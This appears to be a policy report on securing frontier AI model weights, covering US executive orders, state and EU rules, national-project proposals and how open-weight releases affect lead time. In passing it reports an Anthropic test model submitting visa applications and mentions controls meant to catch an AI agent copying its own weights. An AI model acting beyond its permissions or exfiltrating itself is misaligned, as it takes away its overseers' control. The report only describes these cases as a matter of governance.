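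*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Gladstone AI, a company that has advised the US government on AI security, examined the practical obstacles. "Superintelligence" means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. Gladstone warned that existing data centres were vulnerable to spies and saboteurs, and that dependence on components from China gave Beijing a way in. A government that took over the labs would inherit those data centres and suppliers. Gladstone sells its expertise on these risks, so it too has a commercial interest.

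*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, rejects a national race to superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former Google chief executive who invests in AI companies, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which supplied both AI labs and the Pentagon. They expect rival states to sabotage any project that comes close to giving one country lasting dominance, first with cyberattacks and, if those fail, perhaps with strikes on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

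Their chapter on security has a more limited aim than Aschenbrenner's. They want to keep the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, who could not build such models themselves. Better protection against insiders and hackers would help, and would not require merging the labs. But it would not keep these actors from getting a dangerous model if another developer published an equally dangerous one.

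### Would one project be easier to defend?

A merger would let the state concentrate its best security staff, its intelligence and its few highly secure buildings on one organisation. American labs would also no longer have to worry about a domestic rival overtaking them while they improved their security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points out that states were heavily involved in earlier technologies of similar importance, including nuclear weapons and space exploration, and argues that the safety and security of very powerful AI may be beyond the private sector.

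Whether a single project would reduce the risk of theft depends on how attackers respond. Suppose, with invented figures, that three labs have equally good models and each faces an independent 10 per cent chance of theft in a year. The chance that spies get at least one model is then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. A single project with the same defences would face a 10 per cent chance if spies tried no harder than they had against one lab, but about 27 per cent if they made all three attempts on it.

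Better security would reduce the risk in either case. If government help halved each lab's risk to 5 per cent, the chance of losing at least one of the three models would fall to about 14 per cent without a merger. A merged project with the same help would face a risk of between 5 and 14 per cent, depending on how much of their effort attackers shifted to it. In the worst case, most of the improvement comes from the help, which government could give to several labs.

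The figures don't account for how much a successful thief would get. Each of the three labs has some insights that the others lack, while a merged project would hold them all. A merged project would also be a better target for sabotage, because one attack could stop the whole national effort. But the three labs probably use many of the same chips and suppliers, so one flaw could expose all of them, and their risks would not be fully independent.

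The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, gives little reason to think that a government AI project would keep its secrets. It had military guards, isolated sites and strict rules about who could know what. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at its Los Alamos laboratory, still gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. The US government was also able to make the Manhattan Project secret from the start, whereas an AI project would begin with methods that thousands of people already know. Some of those people would not join the project or could not get a clearance.

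Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very powerful AI, tentatively opposed merging Western AGI projects into one in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), mainly because of the danger of concentrated power. It was uncertain how a merger would affect information security. A single project would end the race between Western labs, but it might intensify the race with China, whose government could see the project as a bid for dominance.

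### Who would control the project?

Today an official who wants to misuse a frontier model needs a company's cooperation. Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's terms because it owned the model and had other customers, and a court could then hear both sides. In a national project, there might be no independent company that could refuse. If one organisation also had by far the most capable AI, outsiders would have no comparable model to check its work with, and its leaders could use the technology against political opponents or to stay in office.

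Secrecy would make this harder to prevent. The measures that keep foreign spies out of a project also keep out journalists, most members of Congress and independent researchers. A clearance system can punish whistleblowers as well as spies. Congress could appoint cleared inspectors from outside the executive branch, require several people to approve any major use of the model, and log its instructions for later review. But all these checks would depend on officials obeying the law in a crisis.

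In *Locked Down*, Leicht sees tighter state control as more or less inevitable, because the security risks are real and states have always absorbed powerful technologies. He therefore looks for security measures that distribute power as well as concentrate it. Otherwise, he fears, frontier AI could end up in the hands of the intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees.

Government could supply intelligence, vetting and secure sites to several competing labs, under a law that limited what it could demand in return. This would preserve some rivalry between the labs and leave companies able to say no. It would also cost more than a single site and give spies more places to target. The proposals in the table can be combined, since the government could offer help to every lab and attach conditions to its loans while Congress debated binding standards.

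| Option | Among its proposers or analysts | Who would probably pay | Who would check security | Effect on open release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help on request | Hersman; IAPS; CSET | Taxpayers | The lab itself, with government tests if it wants them | None | A careless lab can decline |
| Industry certification | Mitch and colleagues | Member companies | Third-party auditors and a committee | None, unless members agree on limits | Labs can stay out or leave |
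| Binding standards | *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*; Mitch and colleagues | Companies, perhaps including fees for examiners | Federal inspectors or independent assessors | Depends on the law; a licence could block release | Heavy burden, and usually needs Congress |
| Conditions on contracts, land or power | IFP; Mitch and colleagues | Shared between companies and the public | Independent assessors or the agency granting the benefit | Possible, unless the terms forbid it | Covers only companies that want the benefit |
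| National project | Aschenbrenner | Mostly taxpayers, perhaps with private partners | The state, largely in secret | Unlikely for the project's own models; others could still publish | One rich target and concentrated power |

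## What have governments required so far?

The US federal government has mostly chosen the lightest of these options. It offers to test powerful models before release and to help labs improve their security, but companies can decline either. Binding requirements to protect model weights come from a few US states and the European Union.

Testing a model is different from securing a lab, though people often confuse the two. Tests measure what someone could do with the model, such as break into a bank's network, while security determines who can copy or alter it. A lab could put its model through every government test and still keep the weights on a badly protected server. Excellent security also wouldn't stop a lab from selling a model that helps criminals.

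### Voluntary tests before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a review of models with advanced cyber abilities.

The agencies had to develop a classified benchmark (a secret set of tests) and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. A developer can ask for a decision while it is building a model. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and they can jointly choose the "trusted partners" that get access next. One aim is to protect critical infrastructure. For example, a power company might use the model to find weaknesses in its network before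 criminals have anything similar.

The 30 days end when those partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. If partners got a model on 1 March and the public got it on 1 May, the government could have had it since 30 January.

The review period had come down from 90 days, according to R&D World (2026). The article also cites a tracker of how often leading labs release frontier models. The median gap between releases was 49 days in the first part of 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. At that pace, a lab could have had its next model ready before a 90-day review of the last one ended.

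The threshold depends only on cyber abilities, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, a client briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says that because the benchmark is secret, developers of models with strong cyber abilities should expect to have to ask the government whether a model is covered.

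A company that refuses to take part faces no penalty. The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could miss important risks if major developers stay out, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short.

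The order barely addresses the labs' own security. Its statement of policy includes protecting American intellectual property from theft, but its section on frontier models includes no steps for developers to take against theft. The only security requirements in that section apply to the government's own access, which must come with protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. Those protections matter because federal systems could end up holding sensitive details of several companies' models. The Congressional Research Service notes that this would make the systems a potential target.

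President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report who held the weights and what physical and digital measures protected them. It did not set a minimum level of security. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### Help for labs that want it

Trump addressed lab security in a separate document three days after his June order. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the country's most advanced AI, including against distillation.

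The memorandum lists much of the help that companies can't provide for themselves. Agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, run joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems, and pay for security research that no company would do alone. They may also strengthen the physical and digital security of data centres, and give labs the kind of technical support military suppliers already get. Agencies must coordinate their dealings with industry "when practicable", which might mean a company has to talk to fewer officials.

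None of this is binding on labs. The memorandum does not set a security level for them, require inspections or penalise a company that declines help. It does order baseline security practices, but only for the AI systems of defence and intelligence agencies. Agencies don't have to disclose which companies have accepted help, so the public can't tell how many labs are getting it.

Companies that sell to the military face firmer terms, but these concern control of the model. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for certain reasons, including to share threat intelligence.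 An agency could therefore keep warning a lab about foreign spies after a dispute over other matters, but the memorandum does not require it to.

### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

OpenAI had a powerful model ready before the agencies had finished their framework. In late June the White House asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. According to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, a source told CNN that OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Anthropic's Mythos.

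OpenAI agreed, as a step towards a public launch. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer" and that this was "not our preferred long term model". The restricted stage lasted two weeks.

No published rule required any of this, so OpenAI was in principle free to refuse. But the Commerce Department had used an export-control order against Anthropic earlier that month, an example OpenAI could hardly ignore. De Mooy (*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026) thinks labs probably judged that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

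The restriction also shows that limiting a model's release does little to secure a lab. OpenAI had fewer customers who might misuse GPT-5.6 or collect its answers for distillation, but an intruder or a dishonest employee could have copied the weights as easily as before.

### Do secret criteria leave too much to officials?

The White House discussed its framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to publish it, according to Semafor. People familiar with the plan told Politico the vetting would focus on top-tier models from American developers and exempt lower-cost AI software. CNN's sources said it would cover only closed models.

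De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, accepts that government can reasonably review models with advanced cyber abilities before release. But she objects that a review without published thresholds, time limits and appeals is not really a process, because everything depends on what officials decide in each case. A developer can't predict whether its model will be covered, how long officials may extend a review, or what happens when the time runs out. In August roughly 100 organisations had early access to restricted models, and the government had not published how it chose them.

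If officials held back only one of two equally capable models from different labs, outsiders could not tell whether the classified tests or political favour explained the difference. Anthropic has particular reason to worry about this because Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against it.

For decades, the government has published technical thresholds for export controls, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies can tell whether a rule applies to them. It has kept its own assessment methods classified. De Mooy suggests doing the same for AI, with a public list of the hacking abilities that would trigger a review.

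A simpler trigger is the amount of compute used in training, which a developer knows in advance. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. But a developer could deliberately keep a training run just under the threshold, and better algorithms or further training afterwards can make a model more capable without crossing it. De Mooy would therefore use compute only as a first filter.

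She also wants a developer to be free to release its model if a review misses its deadline, unless officials invoke a specific legal power to block the release. Under her proposal, the developer would get written reasons and could appeal to another authority. The government would publish each year how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

The main reply is that publishing the tests would help attackers. Semafor argues that the review's real use is to give the government early notice of what is coming, which could help with both cyber attack and defence and is "something you’d want to keep private anyway". There is good reason to hide the test questions, because a foreign intelligence service could learn from them which techniques the NSA takes most seriously, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold.

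Security is a poor reason to hide the deadline or the route of appeal, since neither would help anyone break into a network. The threshold is a less clear case. Publishing it might tell attackers roughly what worries the NSA, but developers already advertise many of their models' abilities at release. Semafor also suggests that the framework may not contain much worth hiding yet, because nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe. If that is right, the government would lose little by publishing the framework.

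Days after signing the June order, the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments of models, which had been another source of public information. The centre is the government's main AI testing body, but its annual budget is only $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (2026), an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo.

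### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

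The accord commits companies to find and fix safety problems, but it does not require them to notify a regulator and sets no deadlines for reporting. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed dates for some of the controls. By the end of the year, each is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

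The White House describes these milestones in terms of how models behave. For example, the controls should ensure that models do not reach "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such controls might catch an AI agent trying to copy its own weights, but they would do little to stop an engineer or a foreign hacker from copying them. The companies choose and presumably pay the auditors, and the deadlines are voluntary commitments, so a company that misses one has not broken the law.

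Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days after the signing. Jay Clayton chairs the group and leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office. As of early October, nothing the White House had released gave the group a role in enforcing the accord, as El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, have since begun leading a working group on the accord.

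The Force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, which began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how government should handle the technology. The Force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI's risks, which will cover cyberattacks on vital services, biological and other technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses, and how to keep models under control. Members did not take up new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

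Michael is building a system for labs to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which would presumably cover the theft of model weights. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the Force's leaders had already warned companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated". But as Delo points out, no federal law or regulation requires AI companies to report security incidents. The Force is not a regulator, though its members' own agencies have more power. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, could act against a lab that deceived customers about its security.

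The Force reported again on 12 November, when Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers. Members also discussed how to get banks, energy companies and similar businesses to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. Companies that share such information rely on the 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which was due to expire in December, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. If Congress let the law lapse, a lab that monitored its network for intruders and shared what it found could face more legal risk.

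Congress has not filled the gap. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, still a discussion draft in July, relies on transparency rules, independent audits and security testing of frontier systems. These measures would protect weights only if auditors had to inspect the lab's defences as well as the model. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it received a report of a serious incident. This could reveal a theft of weights, but only after it had happened. That bill has stalled, and Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

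### Security duties in three states

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies most of its duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Each company must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by insiders or outsiders.

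The law lets each company choose its own level of protection. A lab could promise defences equivalent to SL2 or SL4 and comply with the law in either case, as long as it kept its promise. It can change the framework later if it publishes the new version and explains why. It can also redact passages to protect its trade secrets or security, which is sensible but makes the promise harder for outsiders to judge.

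California relies on published documents and employee reports rather than state inspections of the labs. The law protects employees who make reports from retaliation, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. But a theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence agency secretly copied a model and used it for research, the company would not have to report it.

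New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it to follow California's approach closely, including the published framework and the focus on unreleased weights. New York is stricter than California about reporting deadlines and repeated violations. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees developers, and the attorney general brings cases.

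Illinois imposes a more direct duty. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act will require large frontier developers to adopt safeguards for model weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access, according to Nee in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. If that description is accurate, a lab could not comply just by disclosing that its security is weak.

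A national lab can't easily run a separate security system for each state, so the strictest state's rules may become the minimum for the whole country. But a fine of $1 million or even $3 million is trivial compared with the cost of advanced security, and far too small to change the decision of a company like the hypothetical one described earlier.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the models and their physical infrastructure. The systemic-risk category normally starts at 10^25 operations used in training. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, while Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirement by other means.

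Under the Code's security commitment, a company defines a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any others it expects. A March 2025 draft asked for protection equivalent to at least RAND's SL3. The final version covers roughly the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop, but it no longer ties companies to an outside scale.

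The Code is much more specific about methods than the American laws. Under the Code, a company keeps a register of every device and place that holds unreleased weights, encrypts them in storage and in transit, and limits who can reach them. It also screens staff who have access and has independent experts test its defences. The company can replace some of the listed measures with others that achieve the same purpose.

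The European Commission's AI Office supervises these requirements. Signatories send it their safety and security frameworks and a report on each covered model. They must also send it an initial report of any serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and the Code expressly counts copying weights out of the company as such a breach. This duty applies even if nobody has been hurt, unlike California's.

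Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine these companies in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. A fine that large could change a board's decision about security, but the Commission would first have to show that the company's protection was inadequate.

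China has many AI rules, and its internet regulator recently called for safety testing and for safeguards against system vulnerabilities. But according to Delo, authority is scattered across several ministries and agencies, some of which lack technical capacity. Many of the best-qualified experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's most advanced models or internal records.

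### What happens once weights are public

The duty in California's SB 53 covers "unreleased model weights", so it ends for any weights that a developer publishes. The case of a closed model on public sale is less clear, but the natural reading is that the duty continues, because customers can use the model but can't obtain its weights. SB 53 has no exception for a closed model that is no better than one already available to download.

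The European code covers both situations by requiring a company to protect a model "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". Mistral, for example, would have to guard a covered model throughout training but could stop once it released the parameters. The rule protects the model from tampering before release, when a hidden flaw could get into every later copy.

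The Code also exempts a closed model from the security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. If an open model only equals the closed one, the commitment still applies. But on Raschka's figures, open models are close enough behind that one might overtake a closed model within months of its release and end the commitment for it.

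The exemption may be hard to apply because models rarely differ in only one respect. A closed model could be worse than a freely available one at mathematics and writing but much better at finding flaws in software. A company that relied on an average score could then stop protecting the closed model, even if a hostile state wanted it for that ability. It is safer to read the exemption as requiring the freely available model to be better at everything that makes the closed one dangerous.

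## Does releasing weights openly defeat the purpose of securing them?

The European exemption reflects a common view that there is little point in guarding a model if anyone can download a better one. By the same reasoning, a government seems to contradict itself when it helps one company secure its weights and encourages another to release comparable ones.

The US administration currently offers AI labs help against foreign spies, but it also wants to support American open-source AI. Sean Cairncross said in August that American open-source AI had a "tremendous role", according to The Straits Times. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models.

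### The conflict argument

In its simplest form, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Guarding a model's weights is worthwhile because adversaries should not have the model's abilities.
2. Publishing the weights of an equally capable model gives adversaries those abilities.
3. Therefore, a policy that guards one model and allows the release of its equal defeats itself.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises often don't fit the facts.

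The open model may be weaker than the closed one, in which case security protects the capabilities that only the closed model has. A closed model that could break into a power company's network would be worth guarding even if an open model wrote equally good essays.

The open model may also come out months after an equally capable closed one, in which case securing the closed model's weights delays wider access to those capabilities. If the closed model finds flaws in widely used software, its developer can warn the companies responsible, giving them time to fix the flaws before the open model is released.

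Finally, even when equally capable models are free to download, there are reasons to guard a closed model besides keeping its abilities from an adversary. A hospital that relies on the model needs to know that nobody has planted a backdoor in it. A thief who steals the weights behind a popular service can also practise attacks on an exact copy, unseen by the developer, until one works on the service too.

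### How open release changes lead time

Lead time is the time between a model's completion and the moment an adversary has an equal one. The adversary can steal the model, download an open equivalent or develop its own, so the lead time ends when the first of these happens. In symbols, L = min(T, D, A), where T is the time until theft, D the time until an equal open model appears, and A the time the adversary would need to develop one alone.

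Suppose, with invented figures, that an adversary would need nine months to match a lab's model independently, but would steal the model after one month if it were unguarded. If no equivalent model is openly released, perfect security extends the lab's lead from one month to nine, a gain of eight months. If one is released after four months, perfect security extends the lead to four months, a gain of three.

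| Illustrative lead time, in months | No open equivalent | Open equivalent after 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| No security: theft after 1 month | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate security: theft after 3 months | 3 | 3 |
| Strong security: theft after 6 months | 6 | 4 |
| Perfect security: no theft | 9 | 4 |

Moderate security adds two months to this lab's lead whether or not the open model exists. Open release reduces the value of security only when the security prevents theft for more than four months. If the lab's security is perfect, open release shortens its lead by five months. A government that plans to spend billions on SL5 therefore has more reason to worry about open releases than one whose labs can't stop a thief.

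Real security reduces the chance of theft rather than delaying it by a fixed period. If a lab's defences left a 40 per cent chance of theft after one month and otherwise prevented it, the average lead without an open equivalent would be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 9, or 5.8 months. If an open equivalent appeared after four months, the average lead would be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4, or 2.8 months. Compared with certain theft after one month, the defences would add an average of 4.8 months in the first case and 1.8 in the second.

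The three-month gain recurs with every model, so the adversary stays four months behind instead of one for as long as the lab maintains its security and the open developers keep their pace. The median gap between frontier releases in early 2026 was 49 days, and at that rate three months is nearly two releases.

The figures change greatly with the adversary. The next table, also invented, compares what perfect security gains against three of them.

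| Illustrative figures, in months | Time to develop an equal model alone | Time to steal an unguarded model | Gain from perfect security, no open equivalent | Gain with an open equivalent after 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with strong AI labs | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| State with good spies but weak labs | 36 | 1 | 35 | 3 |
| Criminal gang | Never | 6 | No limit | 0 |

Open release makes little difference to the state with strong labs, which would soon have an equal model anyway, but it matters far more for the other two. The gang can wait for the open model, and once it is released, securing the weights no longer protects against the gang.

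China is the adversary American officials mention most, and it resembles the state in the top row. Chinese companies also publish many of the best open models. When Moonshot releases one, the Chinese government presumably gains little, because it could have asked a company under its own jurisdiction for access. Criminals, and governments without such companies, gain much more.

### How far behind are open models?

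The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by about four months. It used its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open model so far and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The estimate is the average gap between those two dates.

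The estimated gap depends heavily on what counts as "not significantly better". Every score is uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. When it required the open model's main score to be higher than the closed model's, the average gap grew to six months.

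Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Kimi had not caught up by the stricter test, but the two models could count as level under the more generous one, because each score has a margin of error of several points.

Over the same period, the average gap in ability was eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, which is another reason to think the four-month estimate makes open models look closer than they were. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the gap averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

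A model's hacking ability matters more to national security than its average ability across all tasks. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models for hacking ability since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

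The institute used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert difficulty, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak code. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

The other test measured whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. The model had to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it can't do the next step.

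Later measurements vary. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber abilities, while in December Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on general benchmarks. These studies used different tests, so their figures don't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

### Why the measured gap may mislead

A model can match the frontier on one benchmark and still trail it on others. In August, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, compared with 83.8 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78 per cent, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In a six-hour test of the same kind of skill, GLM-5.3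 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Someone who saw only the CyberGym result might conclude that Mythos 5 no longer needed guarding.

Government tests of other Chinese models had similar results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and its British counterpart then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder reported that it did better than GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest levels of ExploitBench.

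Open models may also look better on public benchmarks than they are. Epoch AI notes that they tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. But AISI did not try to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

A lag of only months can also mean a large gap in ability. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a widely used index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. This 18-point gap is consistent with Raschka's figure of 93 days if closed models improved quickly in that time. The index had also recently added tests on which Chinese models did worse.

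Benchmarks are a poor guide to whether a model is useful for real work, and a model can do well on them long before people rely on it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 for anything economically valuable (surely an exaggeration), whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's sales.

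Some attacks don't require a model near the frontier. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers time to work out the flaw. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. A better closed model protects Firefox users from this only if defenders have used it to speed up their own work.

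### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the true gap because the top closed developers sometimes hold back their best models, whether out of caution or to protect their business. Anthropic, for example, restricted the release of Mythos in April.

Lead time starts when a lab completes a model, whereas the published gaps are measured from the model's release. In the earlier example, suppose the lab kept the model to itself for three months and the open equivalent appeared four months after the public release. The adversary would then wait seven months to download an equal model, and perfect security would delay the adversary by six months instead of three. Security is therefore most valuable before a model is released, which is also when the lab's own researchers are still working on it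 and need access.

Developers that release weights openly also have unreleased models. In August, Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A government with influence over such a company might use the model before anyone could download it. The gap between the best unreleased American and Chinese models could be wider or narrower than the gap between released ones, and outsiders can't measure it.

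### If a hostile state will steal the weights anyway

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, answered the conflict argument differently in a July 2024 letter defending open release. TIME quoted him as writing that closing models "will not work and will only disadvantage the U.S. and its allies". He argued that China is good at espionage and that most technology companies are far from secure enough to stop it from stealing advanced weights. He concluded that closing models would leave the best ones available to a few big companies and America's adversaries, but not to start-ups and universities.

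Zuckerberg's description of the labs' security still looks plausible if OpenAI and Anthropic have reached SL3 at best, as the Financial Times reported. In the example, an adversary that is certain to steal a model after one month gains nothing when an equally capable model is released openly after four months.

However, labs and governments can improve security. If better defences held off the thief for six months, the same open model would shorten the lead time by two months. Zuckerberg's argument therefore weakens as security improves, and a government that accepted it would have less reason to pay for better security. How strong the argument is in the long run depends on whether SL5 is achievable.

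The argument also treats theft by one state as equivalent to release to everyone. An intelligence agency that steals a model has good reasons to keep it secret, because publishing it would alert the lab and give the model to the agency's rivals. The agency might still share its copy with an ally or a favoured company, and somebody might leak it. Until that happens, criminals and other governments do not have the model, whereas an open release is certain to reach all of them at once.

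Closing the weights disadvantages friendly users, as Zuckerberg argues, but less than he claims. A start-up or university can still pay to use a closed model, but it can't run the model privately or alter it freely, and it depends on the developer's prices and rules.

Meta's own decisions fit poorly with the claim that closing models is futile. Zuckerberg said on a podcast in 2024 that open-sourcing AI might not be safe if its capabilities changed significantly (Fortune, 2025). In 2026 Meta declined to release the weights of its Muse Spark model, citing safety, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. If the only people who might misuse Muse Spark were foreign spies who would steal it anyway, keeping the weights private would have achieved nothing. The decision makes more sense if Meta was worried about people who could download a model but not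 steal one.

Meta has since pledged to open a version of Muse Spark. In August it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a personal computer with one graphics card. Publishing a small model like this need not shorten anyone's lead, since an adversary who wants a model as good as the best closed ones still has to get it some other way.

### When foreign developers set the open frontier

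A company that keeps its weights closed cannot stop other developers from releasing theirs. An adversary can download open weights from anywhere in the world, so D in the formula is the time until any developer publishes an equally capable model. A rule that stops one developer from publishing lengthens D only if that developer would have published first.

An American ban on open releases in December 2026 would probably not have affected an adversary that wanted the best open model. By Raschka's figures, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 84 days closer to the frontier than Amazon's Ergo, so the adversary would still have had Kimi. If Moonshot had stopped publishing instead, the best open model would have been 84 days further behind the frontier, assuming no other developer had a model between the two.

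Muse Spark was an exception. It scored 155.1 in Epoch AI's data when Meta launched it in April 2026, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was then two months old. Kimi K2.6, released with open weights 12 days later, scored 151.6. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights at launch, it would have been the most capable open model and cut the gap between open and closed models to about two months. By keeping the weights private, Meta preserved some of the lead time of every closed American lab. A ban on open release would have preserved the same lead time if Meta had wanted to publish them.

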